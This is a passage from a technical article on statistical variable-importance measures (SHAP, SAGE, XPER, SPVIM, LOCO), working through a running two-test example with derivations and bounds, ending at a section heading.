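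Jullum and colleagues prefer the conditional version because the marginal one relies on combinations of inputs that may never occur. If the two tests always gave the same result, the models $x_1$ and $11x_1 - 10x_2$ would make the same prediction for every patient. For a patient with a result of 1 on both tests, marginal SHAP gives 1 and 0 under the first model but 11 and −10 under the second. Conditional SHAP gives one half to each test under both models. A programmer checking what happens when someone mistypes a result would want to know about the 11 and the −10, but they would make no sense to a doctor who wants to learn about the disease.

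Conditional SHAP can also reveal inputs that act as proxies for a variable left out of the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so marginal SHAP gave it zero importance, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with the inputs. Conditional SHAP could likewise give importance to a sensitive attribute, such as race, that a bank has removed from its model but that other inputs partly predict.

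Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general, and they present one experiment in favor of each. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and imagined applicants trying to lower their predicted risk. Each applicant replaced up to ten inputs with their average values, in the order that SHAP ranked them. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because changing one input while holding the rest fixed is the kind of change that marginal SHAP measures.

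The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. It fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to pick one variable from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP also credited genes that the lasso had dropped. However, the difference depends on the model. An elastic net tends to keep correlated variables together, so the fitted model already spreads the credit among them.

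### What current software computes

According to Jullum and colleagues, almost all packages compute only marginal values. Their package, shapr, estimates conditional values, either by simulating the missing inputs given the known ones or by fitting a regression that predicts the model's output from the known inputs.

The tree explainer in the Python library SHAP handles models built from decision trees. According to the library's documentation, since version 0.47 it computes marginal values by default if the user supplies a background dataset and "path-dependent" values otherwise. Two analysts can therefore explain the same model with the same function and get different quantities because only one of them supplied a background dataset. The tree explainer in another library, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method by default.

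The path-dependent method follows a case down each tree. When it reaches a split on an unknown input, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. The result is meant to approximate the conditional payoff, but Jullum and colleagues warn that it is often severely biased. One reason is that the method gives zero to any input the trees never split on. If a tree splits only on the laboratory test, the bedside test gets zero, even though its correct conditional value would be close to $0.4x_2$ if the tree approximated our regression function well.

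SHAP values also depend on the scale of the prediction. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular program for fitting trees, the SHAP library explains the logarithm of the odds by default. A SHAP value of 0.5 then means that an input raised that logarithm by 0.5, not the probability.

### From single predictions to a global summary

A SHAP value applies to one patient. To summarize these values across a population, analysts usually report the *mean absolute SHAP*, $E|\phi_j(X)|$. They take absolute values because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel.

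In the example, the marginal SHAP value for the laboratory test is $x_1$. A standard normal variable has a mean absolute value of about 0.80, so the summary is 0.80 for the laboratory test and 0 for the bedside test. The conditional SHAP value for the laboratory test is $X_1 - 0.4X_2$, which has variance $1 + 0.16 - 0.64 = 0.52$, so the laboratory test gets $\sqrt{0.52} \times 0.80 \approx 0.58$ and the bedside test gets $0.4 \times 0.80 \approx 0.32$.

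These numbers are in the units of the prediction, such as days, and their sum is not generally meaningful. The conditional numbers sum to 0.90, but the predictions differ from their mean by only 0.80 on average.

Mean absolute SHAP also does not measure accuracy. If a faulty model predicts $2x_1$ instead of $x_1$, every SHAP value doubles, and so does their mean absolute value, because the laboratory test has twice as much influence on the predictions. But the model's mean squared error is now 2, the same as the variance of the outcome, so its R-squared is zero and its predictions are no better than guessing the average for everyone.

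### Dividing a model's performance

To account for accuracy, we can divide a fitted model's performance instead of its predictions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee do this with SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which they proposed in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. They begin with the model's average prediction given the inputs in a set, $\bar f_s(x) = E[f(X) \mid X_s = x_s]$, which is the conditional payoff from above. They then score it against the true outcomes with a loss function $\ell$, where lower is better. The payoff is the reduction in loss compared with using the model's average prediction for everybody:

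$$v_f(s) = E\bigl[\ell(\bar f_\emptyset, Y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(\bar f_s(X), Y)\bigr] .$$

With squared error, dividing SAGE values by the variance of $Y$ puts them on the scale of R-squared. Under the faulty model $2x_1$, both tests correctly have a SAGE value of zero because the model gains no accuracy from either.

SAGE is useful for monitoring a model after training. Covert and colleagues took a model that predicts whether a bank's customers will respond to marketing, and changed the units of call duration in the test data from minutes to seconds or hours. The SAGE value of call duration revealed the mismatch between the model and the data. SPVIM could not have revealed it, because SPVIM does not evaluate the fitted model, and call duration carries the same information in any unit.

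Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2022) propose a similar measure, XPER (eXplainable PERformance), in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*. It works with many performance scores, including AUC. When they applied it to a model of car loan defaults, they found that the inputs that contribute most to performance may not be those that contribute most to the predictions.

XPER and SAGE differ in the order of averaging. SAGE averages the model's predictions over the missing inputs and then scores the result, whereas XPER scores each prediction and then averages the scores. Hué and colleagues explain in the appendices to their paper that this changes the starting point. With no inputs known, SAGE begins from a constant prediction, while XPER begins from the model's performance when the outcome is unrelated to the inputs.

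For the two tests, this means pairing each patient's outcome with another patient's laboratory result. The mean squared error is then $2 + 1 = 3$, and R-squared is $1 - 3/2 = -0.5$. Using each patient's own laboratory result raises R-squared to 0.5, so the laboratory test has an XPER value of 1.0 and the bedside test has a value of 0. The laboratory test's importance is larger than the model's R-squared because it is measured from a starting point of −0.5.

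Hué and colleagues object to methods that fit a new model for each set of variables, because leaving variables out of a regression can bias its coefficients. This objection is fair if we want to explain a particular model, but it does not apply to the population question. The bedside test has a coefficient of zero in the full regression function and 0.8 in the best function of the bedside test alone. The 0.8 is the correct coefficient for a clinic that has only the bedside test, although an econometrician might call it omitted-variable bias.

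### Two choices that separate the measures

Two choices separate these measures: whether to study a fitted model or the population, and whether to divide a prediction or predictive performance.

| | Divides a prediction | Divides predictive performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Studies a fitted model** | SHAP | SAGE, XPER |
| **Studies the population** | SHAP curve | SPVIM |

Replacing the fitted model in SHAP with the true regression function $\mu$ gives the *SHAP curve*. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) study its marginal version in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. Each variable has its own curve, which gives the variable's SHAP value at every possible input. In practice $\mu$ is unknown, so the curve has to be estimated from data. In our example the model already is $\mu$, so the SHAP values computed above are points on the curves.

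An informative variable can get no credit even when we study the population. The marginal SHAP curve of the bedside test is zero everywhere, although the test alone can explain 32% of the variance. So for every measure except SPVIM, we must also choose how to treat missing variables. The following values all use the true regression function, and the performance measures use R-squared.

| Measure | Laboratory test | Bedside test |
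|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.80 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| XPER | 1.00 | 0 |
| SAGE with marginal averaging | 0.50 | 0 |
| SAGE | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| SPVIM | 0.34 | 0.16 |

### When SAGE equals SPVIM

The last two rows agree because the example meets three conditions. The model is the best function of all the variables, the averaging is conditional, and, under the chosen loss, averaging the best full model gives the best model for every smaller set of variables. Covert and colleagues show that under these conditions the SAGE payoff equals the greatest reduction in loss achievable by any function of the variables in the set. SAGE is then the SPVIM for that loss, up to rescaling.

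Squared error meets the condition on the loss. The best full model is $\mu(X) = E[Y \mid X]$, and averaging it over the missing variables gives

$$E\bigl[\mu(X) \mid X_s\bigr] = E[Y \mid X_s] = \mu_s(X),$$

which is the oracle for the set $s$. The logarithmic loss behind deviance works in the same way for predicted probabilities, as does any *strictly proper* score, meaning one that a forecaster can optimize only by reporting the true probabilities. With the logarithmic loss, the payoff is also the *mutual information* between the outcome and the variables in the set, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

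If any condition fails, the two measures can differ. The faulty model $2x_1$ is not the best possible, and its SAGE values are 0 and 0 instead of 0.34 and 0.16. Marginal averaging gives 0.50 and 0 even with the best model. Covert and colleagues use marginal averaging in their own experiments as an approximation that is easier to compute, and they acknowledge that it brings the results closer to the model's mechanism and further from the information in each variable.

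Classification accuracy can violate the condition on the loss. Suppose three equally large groups of patients have survival probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The most accurate classifier predicts survival for the first group and death for the other two. If we don't know a patient's group and average these predictions, survival gets a weight of one third, so we predict death. But averaging the probabilities before rounding gives 57%, the overall survival rate, so the most accurate prediction is survival.

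### Why SPVIM is not a marginal measure

Some recent papers treat SPVIM as a marginal measure when it is a conditional one. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, describes Williamson and Feng's framework as "closely tied to the marginal (not conditional) interpretation". An appendix by Whitehouse and colleagues lists related work by Williamson among papers that use marginal expectations, though it later correctly describes SPVIM as using the best function of each set of variables. The appendix also calls SAGE equivalent to SPVIM without mentioning the conditions this requires.

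SPVIM scores each set of variables by its oracle, and the oracles for R-squared, deviance, accuracy and AUC all depend on $E[Y \mid X_s]$, which is a conditional average of the regression function, as the equation above shows. If SPVIM were a marginal measure, the bedside test would have an importance of 0 instead of 0.16. The confusion may come partly from Williamson and Feng's name for $v(s)$, the "marginal oracle predictiveness". They use "marginal" to mean that the set is considered on its own, not that its correlation with other variables is ignored.

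This mistake can make existing work appear to be missing from the literature. Gnasso proposes a conditional version of SAGE with confidence intervals, and writes that no earlier method combined conditional averaging with valid inference in large samples. The proposed measure is the Shapley effect of a model. When the model is the true regression function, this effect equals the SPVIM for R-squared up to a constant factor, and Williamson and Feng had already provided confidence intervals for that SPVIM in 2020.

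## What the population measure reveals about SHAP values, and what it does not

SPVIM gives one number for each variable, whereas a SHAP curve gives one for every possible patient. For conditional SHAP and R-squared, the SPVIM number limits how large the SHAP values can be. Whitehouse and colleagues write in an appendix that SPVIM can measure a variable's contribution to R-squared or accuracy but "cannot be used to recover" quantities such as the mean or variance of the SHAP curve. They are right about the variance, but the two measures are more closely related in this case than their statement suggests.

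The mean of a variable's SHAP values over the population is always zero, so we don't need to recover it. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, call it uninteresting for that reason. In the conditional version, the expected prediction has the same population average whichever inputs we know, so learning one more input changes nothing on average. In the marginal version, a set's average payoff is the average prediction when we combine one random patient's inputs in the set with another's inputs outside it. The two patients are interchangeable, so a set and its complement have the same average payoff. Each average gain from adding a variable is therefore cancelled by an equal and opposite gain with the same Shapley weight. Because the mean is zero, the variance of a variable's SHAP values equals their mean square.

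### The covariance identity

Let $\phi_j(X)$ be the conditional SHAP value of variable $j$ for the true regression function $\mu$, and let $\mu_s(X) = E[Y \mid X_s]$ be the oracle for the set $s$, as before. Write $D_s$ for the change in the expected prediction when variable $j$ joins $s$, and $w_s$ for the Shapley weight of that set. Then

$$D_s = \mu_{s \cup \{j\}}(X) - \mu_s(X), \qquad \phi_j(X) = \sum_{s \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} w_s D_s .$$

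Among patients with the same values of $X_s$, the difference $\mu(X) - \mu_s(X)$ averages zero. It is therefore uncorrelated with any function of $X_s$, including $\mu_s(X)$ itself, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mu_s, \mu) = \mathrm{Var}(\mu_s) = \mathrm{Var}(Y)\, v(s) .$$

The second equality is the formula for the R-squared of a set. Applying this to both parts of $D_s$ and averaging with the Shapley weights gives

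$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\phi_j(X), \mu(X)\bigr) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) \sum_{s} w_s \bigl\{ v(s \cup \{j\}) - v(s) \bigr\} = \mathrm{Var}(Y)\, \psi_j .$$

A variable's SPVIM multiplied by the variance of the outcome $Y$ is the covariance between the variable's SHAP values and the predictions $\mu(X)$. We can replace $\mu(X)$ with $Y$ in this covariance because the noise in $Y$ is uncorrelated with every function of the inputs.

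In the running example, the bedside test's SHAP value is $0.4X_2$ and the prediction is $X_1$. Their covariance is $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, which equals the outcome's variance times the test's SPVIM, $2 \times 0.16$.

So anyone who knows the conditional SHAP curves and the distribution of the inputs can calculate every SPVIM for R-squared. This section considers how much they could learn about the curves from the SPVIMs.

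### A limit on the size of SHAP values

The change $D_s$ is uncorrelated with $\mu_s$, for the same reason as above. The variance of $\mu_{s \cup \{j\}}$ is therefore the variance of $\mu_s$ plus the mean square of $D_s$:

$$E[D_s^2] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu_{s \cup \{j\}}) - \mathrm{Var}(\mu_s) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) \bigl\{ v(s \cup \{j\}) - v(s) \bigr\} .$$

For each patient, the SHAP value is a weighted average of the changes $D_s$, with weights that add up to one. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

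$$E[\phi_j(X)^2] \le \sum_s w_s E[D_s^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y)\, \psi_j .$$

The mean absolute SHAP cannot exceed the square root of the mean square, which gives

$$E|\phi_j(X)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Y)\, \psi_j} .$$

The bedside test has a mean squared SHAP of $0.4^2 = 0.16$, half the limit of 0.32. Its mean absolute SHAP is 0.32, which is also below the corresponding limit of $\sqrt{0.32} \approx 0.57$.

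The covariance identity also implies that the mean squared SHAP value is at least $\{\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,\psi_j\}^2 / \mathrm{Var}(\mu(X))$, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In the running example, the predictions have variance 1.

| | Laboratory test | Bedside test |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| **Mean squared SHAP** | **0.52** | **0.16** |
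| Upper limit, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,\psi_j$ | 0.68 | 0.32 |

A variable's SPVIM is therefore zero if and only if its conditional SHAP value is zero for every patient, except possibly for a set of patients whose inputs have total probability zero.

Both limits are guaranteed only for SHAP values computed from the true regression function. The faulty model $2x_1$ doubles every SHAP value, which raises the bedside test's mean squared SHAP value to 0.64, twice the upper limit. For a fitted model, the same algebra gives an upper limit based on the model's own Shapley effects, the measure that Gnasso proposes.

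### Where the gap comes from

The gap between the mean squared SHAP and its upper limit equals the weighted variance of the changes $D_s$ across sets, averaged over patients. The bedside result changes the expected prediction by $0.8x_2$ if we learn it first and by nothing if we learn it second. Both changes lie $0.4x_2$ from their average, so the mean squared deviation is 0.16, which is the whole gap.

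Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, point out that a variable that influences a prediction can get a SHAP value of zero because positive and negative changes cancel, while Shapley effects average gains that are never negative. Suppose the prediction is exactly the laboratory result, and a patient has a laboratory result of 0.8 and a bedside result of 2. Learning the laboratory result first raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.8, while learning it second lowers the expected prediction from 1.6 to 0.8. These changes average to zero, so the laboratory test's SHAP value is zero for this patient. The lower limit implies that this cannot happen for every patient if the test has a positive SPVIM.

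The mean squared SHAP value equals $\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,\psi_j$ if the regression function is a sum of separate functions of independent variables, $\mu(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_p(x_p)$. Learning $x_j$ then changes the expected prediction by $g_j(x_j) - E[g_j(X_j)]$, whatever else we know, so both quantities equal the variance of $g_j(X_j)$. Gnasso's simulations use a function of this kind, with five independent standard normal inputs and coefficients of 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The importance values are the squared coefficients, 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, while the mean absolute SHAP values are about 1.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0. The first input is therefore four times as important as the second by the population measure, but twice as important by mean absolute SHAP.

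Because of interactions, SPVIM and mean squared SHAP values can differ even when the inputs are independent. An interaction between two inputs contributes half of its variance to each input's Shapley effect. It also contributes half of its value to each input's SHAP value, so it adds only a quarter of its variance to each mean square. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one input acts alone and explains a variance of 0.4, while two others act only through an interaction with variance 1. The first input ranks below the other two by SPVIM (0.4 against 0.5, before dividing by the variance of the outcome) but above them by mean squared SHAP (0.4 against 0.25).

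Like mean absolute SHAP values, mean squared SHAP values do not generally add up to anything useful, as *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes. In the running example, the mean squares of 0.52 and 0.16 add up to 0.68, but the predictions have variance 1. The missing 0.32 is twice the covariance between the two tests' SHAP values. The covariances of each test's SHAP values with the prediction, 0.68 and 0.32, do add up to 1. An analyst who wants to divide R-squared among features should therefore divide it directly, as *qshap* (2026) does for models built from decision trees, rather than add up squared SHAP values.

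### The same SPVIM with different SHAP summaries

The limits leave room for populations with the same SPVIM and different SHAP values. The simplest examples have only one variable, whose SHAP value is the prediction minus its average. Let the noise have variance 1 and let the variable's effect also have variance 1, so that R-squared and the SPVIM are both 0.5. The effect could take several forms:

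| Effect of the variable | SPVIM | Mean squared SHAP | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus or minus 1 with equal chance | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Standard normal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| About 10 extra days for 1% of patients | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |

An SPVIM of 0.5 does not determine the entry in the last column, even if the variance of the outcome is also known. The third variable might be a rare genetic variant, with a SHAP value of almost 10 for carriers and about −0.1 for everybody else. Squaring these values gives the few carriers far more influence than taking absolute values does.

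The two measures can therefore rank variables differently even in an additive model with independent inputs. Suppose length of stay depends on this variant and on a second measurement that adds or subtracts half a day with equal probability. The variant's SPVIM is four times that of the second measurement, because the variances of their effects are 1 and 0.25. Mean absolute SHAP ranks the second measurement first, at 0.5 compared with 0.20 for the variant. SPVIM for R-squared ranks the variant first because squared error penalizes a ten-day mistake heavily. A hospital that wants to know which variable changes the typical patient's prediction more would prefer the ranking by mean absolute SHAP.

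The mean squared SHAP was the same in all three cases, but SPVIM does not determine it either. In both $Y = (X_1 + X_2)/\sqrt{2} + \varepsilon$ and $Y = X_1 X_2 + \varepsilon$, where the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the noise has variance 1, the outcome has variance 2 and each input has an SPVIM of 0.25. But the mean squared SHAP of each input is 0.5 in the first population and 0.25 in the second. These values are the upper and lower limits, so neither limit can be tightened without more information about the population. The two examples also confirm that SPVIM cannot recover the variance of the SHAP curve.

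### Marginal SHAP escapes the limits

Whitehouse and colleagues study marginal SHAP, and SPVIM gives no such limits for marginal SHAP values. Suppose the outcome depends on how much a patient's weight has changed. Let $X_1$ be today's weight and $X_2$ last month's, both standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.99. The regression function is $\mu(x) = x_1 - x_2$.

The marginal SHAP values are $x_1$ and $-x_2$, so each has a mean square of 1. But the predictions have a variance of only $1 + 1 - 2(0.99) = 0.02$. The two variables have equal SPVIMs by symmetry, so $\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,\psi_j$ is 0.01 for each. The mean squared marginal SHAP value is therefore 100 times the limit that applies to the conditional version. This ratio grows without bound as the correlation approaches 1.

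A patient whose weight was two standard deviations above average both last month and today gets a SHAP value of 2 for today's weight and −2 for last month's, although the prediction is exactly average. The mean squared conditional SHAP value is only about 0.005 for each weight, which is within the limit.

The opposite failure occurs in the running example, where the bedside test has a marginal SHAP value of zero for every patient but an SPVIM of 0.16. The covariance identity fails there too, because a SHAP value that is always zero has zero covariance with any variable. An input's SPVIM can therefore be small when its marginal SHAP values are large, or substantial when they are all zero. When the inputs are independent, marginal and conditional SHAP values are equal, so the identity and both limits also apply to marginal SHAP.

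### The argument in Williamson and Feng's supplement

Williamson and Feng had already looked for a link between the two measures. Their paper compares SPVIM with mean absolute SHAP, and section 10.2 of its supplement discusses when one can stand in for the other. It assumes that some constant $c$ satisfies

$$E\bigl|f_{s \cup \{j\}}(X) - f_s(X)\bigr| \le c \,\bigl\{ V(f_{s \cup \{j\}}, P) - V(f_s, P) \bigr\}$$

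for every set $s$, up to a further constant. In words, the average absolute difference between two oracles is at most a multiple of the gain in predictiveness. If so, a large mean absolute SHAP for the oracle implies a large SPVIM. Williamson and Feng write that the condition holds when the predictiveness measure is convex in the prediction function, and they give mean squared error as an example.

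Squared error does not behave this way. The gain in R-squared is the mean *square* of the difference between the oracles, divided by the variance of the outcome. For small differences, the square is much smaller than the difference itself. Consider one variable whose effect is plus or minus $\delta$ with equal chance, with noise of variance 1:

| $\delta$ | Mean absolute difference | Gain in R-squared | Smallest $c$ that works |
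|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0099 | 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |

In any one population, we can choose $c$ large enough, because there are only finitely many sets and a gain of zero means that the two oracles agree. But the required $c$ grows without limit as the gains shrink, so no single value works for all populations. An analyst who doesn't know the gains cannot choose $c$, so the inequality gives no usable lower limit on the SPVIM.

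The form that does hold for squared error is the limit derived above, which we can rearrange as

$$\psi_j \ge \frac{\bigl(E|\phi_j(X)|\bigr)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

The corrected inequality still supports the direction of Williamson and Feng's conclusion. If the outcome has variance 4 and a variable's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.8, its SPVIM is at least 0.16. The converse still fails, as the rare genetic variant shows. The supplement also defines SHAP using a separate model for each set of variables, which gives conditional SHAP values when those models are the oracles. Its argument therefore would not justify substituting marginal SHAP values for SPVIM, even with the corrected inequality.

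Other scores need their own analysis. For yes-or-no outcomes scored by deviance, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a similar limit on SHAP values for the predicted probability:

$$E[\phi_j(X)^2] \le \tfrac12 H \psi_j, \qquad H = -\pi \log \pi - (1 - \pi)\log(1 - \pi) .$$

No such limit exists for accuracy. The blood test that splits patients into groups with survival probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 has an SPVIM of zero for accuracy, but its SHAP values are −0.15 and +0.15.

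### No sign, no direction and no individual explanation

We cannot tell from SPVIM whether high values of a variable go with high or low outcomes. If the outcome in the running example were $-X_1 + \varepsilon$, both SPVIMs would be unchanged. They would also be unchanged if we replaced $X_1$ in the regression function with any other function of the laboratory result that had the same variance and was equally predictable from the bedside result. SHAP values have a sign, but it need not match the direction of the variable's effect, as the laboratory test's value of −0.3 showed.

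Mase and colleagues illustrate the difference with data on 1,045 Titanic passengers. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts survival from sex, age, ticket class, fare and the number of relatives on board. The Shapley effects of this model rank sex first, followed by class and fare. Unlike these effects, the SHAP values for individual passengers show that some passengers, many of them men outside the lowest class, had a negative value for sex and a positive one for class.

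It is tempting to look for individual explanations by working backwards from SPVIM and asking how much each patient contributes to it. But there are several ways to share out the same population value. Mase and colleagues take the squared distance between a patient's expected prediction and the average as the payoff. Gnasso uses the reduction in the squared distance to the patient's full prediction. The covariance identity suggests a third way, which is to multiply the SHAP value by the difference between the patient's prediction and the average. For the patient with a laboratory result of 0.5 and a bedside result of 2, they give:

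| How the patient's share is calculated | Laboratory test | Bedside test |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the average prediction | −1.03 | 1.28 |
| Reduction in squared distance to the full prediction | 0.73 | −0.48 |
| SHAP value times the prediction's difference from average | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| **Average over all patients, by any method** | **0.68** | **0.32** |

The first method gives the bedside test a large positive share because its result moves the expected prediction far from the average. The second gives it a negative share because that movement is misleading for this patient, whose full prediction is only 0.5. Both descriptions of the patient are sensible, and SPVIM cannot be used to choose between them because all three methods have the same averages.

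SHAP values do explain individual predictions, but they too depend on other patients. Amoukou and Brunel show this with a model that uses different inputs for different people. A simplified version predicts $x_1$ for patients without diabetes and $x_2$ for patients with it. Half of the patients have diabetes, the three inputs ($X_1$, $X_2$ and diabetes status) are independent, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ average zero. For a patient without diabetes, changing $x_2$ would not change the prediction. Yet the SHAP value for $X_2$ is $x_2/4$, because half of the Shapley weight falls on sets that exclude diabetes status, and in those sets learning $x_2$ changes the expected prediction by $x_2/2$. Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping people for whom the same variables matter, measuring LOCO importance within each group, and assigning each person their group's values.

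## Correlated variables, redundancy and causes

An SPVIM of zero is a strong statement about a population, because it requires every gain in the average to be zero:

$$\psi_j = 0 \iff v(s \cup \{j\}) = v(s) \ \text{ for every } s \subseteq N \setminus \{j\} .$$

A variable with an SPVIM of zero adds nothing to the best prediction, whichever of the other variables we already have. A hospital could stop recording it without losing predictiveness, and its absence would still make no difference if the hospital later stopped recording some of the others.

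Other values are harder to interpret. A small SPVIM may mean that a variable carries little information or that many other variables share its information. The hospital might also be able to drop a variable with a large SPVIM without losing any predictive power.

### What zero means under each score

Under R-squared, a gain is zero when the variable does not change the average outcome, so the condition becomes

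$$E[Y \mid X_s, X_j] = E[Y \mid X_s] \ \text{ for every } s .$$

This is weaker than independence. Suppose half of all patients go to a ward where everyone stays five days, and half to a ward where stays of one day and nine days are equally common. The average stay is five days in both, so the ward has an SPVIM of zero, although a patient's chance of a long stay depends heavily on the ward. If the outcome were instead whether a patient stays longer than a week, the chance would be 0% in the first ward and 50% in the second, and the ward's SPVIM would be 0.33.

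Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, trace this to the loss function. Squared error is sensitive only to the mean, while a strictly proper score for the whole distribution of the outcome would detect any dependence. For a yes-or-no outcome the two conditions are equivalent, because the probability of a yes is the mean and determines the whole distribution. For such an outcome, an SPVIM of zero under R-squared, deviance or AUC means that the variable adds no information about the outcome, whichever other variables we already know. This does not hold for accuracy, because a variable can change the probability of a yes without changing the best guess.

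### Leaving one variable out

LOCO looks at only one of the gains that SPVIM averages, the one from adding the variable last:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\}) .$$

The other extreme is the gain from adding the variable first, $v(\{j\}) - v(\emptyset)$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call this "marginal importance", but it is unrelated to marginal SHAP. With two variables, SPVIM is the average of the gains from adding the variable first and adding it last.

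Three populations, all scored by R-squared, show how much the measures can differ. The first is the running example of the laboratory and bedside tests. In the second, $k$ variables are exact copies of one another and together explain a share $r$ of the variance. In the third, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent random signs, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the outcome is their product. The third population could describe a drug that helps patients with one version of a gene and harms the others equally.

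| Population | Variable | Added first | Added last (LOCO) | SPVIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests | Laboratory | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Two tests | Bedside | 0.32 | 0 | 0.16 |
| $k$ exact copies | Each copy | $r$ | 0 | $r/k$ |
| Two random signs | Each sign | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Whichever copy comes first adds all of $r$, and the others add nothing. Each copy comes first in $1/k$ of the orders, so its average contribution is $r/k$. With the random signs, the first leaves the outcome as uncertain as before, and adding the second determines it completely.

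The SPVIM values add up to the R-squared of the full set in all three populations. The LOCO values add up to less than the R-squared in the first two populations, and to 2 in the third, where the R-squared is 1.

LOCO has a weight of $1/p$ in the SPVIM average, so $\psi_j \ge \mathrm{LOCO}_j / p$, with equality for the random signs. A variable with an SPVIM of zero therefore has a LOCO of zero, but the bedside test and the copies have a LOCO of zero and a positive SPVIM.

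Checking only what a variable adds when it comes first and when it comes last can also miss its importance. Suppose the hospital records the gene twice, so that $X_3$ is a copy of $X_1$ in the random-signs population. Then $X_1$ adds nothing in either position, but it adds all the predictiveness when it comes after $X_2$ and before $X_3$. This is the same game as Shapley's glove market, with the two records of the gene as the right gloves. Each record has an SPVIM of 1/6, and the drug has 2/3.

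### SPVIM does not find the smallest sufficient set

Analysts often want the smallest set of variables that predicts as well as all of them. For the two tests, that set is the laboratory test alone, yet the bedside test has an SPVIM of 0.16.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example with three variables in a chain. $X_1$ has variance 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus noise. Each noise term also has variance 1. Once we know $X_3$, the other two variables don't help predict the outcome. But on their own, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance, and their Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. Dividing by the outcome's total variance of 4 gives SPVIMs of 0.08, 0.21 and 0.46.

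Keeping the variables with the highest SPVIMs can also be a mistake. Suppose the outcome in the running example also depends on age, so that $Y = X_1 + 0.5X_3 + \varepsilon$, where $X_3$ is standardized age and is independent of both tests.

| | SPVIM | LOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Bedside test | 0.14 | 0 |
| Age | 0.11 | 0.11 |

An analyst who selects the two variables with the highest SPVIMs keeps both tests and gets an R-squared of 0.44. Keeping the laboratory test and age instead would give 0.56, the same as using all three variables.

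LOCO identifies the right pair here, but if we added an exact copy of the laboratory test, the test and its copy would both have a LOCO of zero. An analyst who dropped every variable with a LOCO of zero would then lose both. Dropping one variable at a time and recomputing LOCO for the rest avoids this.

Zheng and Raskutti propose keeping the Shapley framework but taking the smallest gain instead of the average. In their chain, the smallest gains are 0, 0 and 1, so the measure correctly identifies $X_3$. The method assumes what they call null monotonicity, which means that a variable that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. The random signs violate this assumption. Each sign adds nothing on its own, so its smallest gain is zero, even though removing it would destroy the prediction. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that variables are never independent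 by coincidence. When null monotonicity holds, their measure is zero exactly when LOCO is zero, so its advantage over LOCO must come from more stable estimates.

Redundancy also depends on which prediction functions we allow. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, $X_1$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and $X_2$ and the outcome both equal $X_1^2$. $X_2$ is redundant if we allow any function, since we can square $X_1$, but not if we allow only straight lines, because no straight line in $X_1$ can predict the outcome. SPVIM and LOCO, as defined here, allow any function.

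### Near-copies dilute importance

Because each of $k$ copies gets $r/k$, recording a variable more than once can lower its rank. If one variable explains 60% of the variance and an independent one explains 30%, the first is twice as important. If the hospital then records the first variable on three devices, each reading gets 0.2 and ranks below the second variable, although nothing about the patients has changed.

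Imperfect copies have a milder effect. Suppose the hospital in the running example buys a second bedside machine that is as accurate as the first but makes independent errors. The laboratory test's SPVIM falls from 0.34 to 0.26 and its LOCO falls from 0.18 to 0.11. The first bedside test's SPVIM falls from 0.16 to 0.12. Both measures depend on which variables someone chose to record.

*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025), a study of which variables predict who benefits from a treatment, notes that leave-one-out importance is close to zero when a variable is highly correlated with even one other variable. The Shapley value gets close to zero only when the variable is highly correlated with many others.

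### The case against Shapley values

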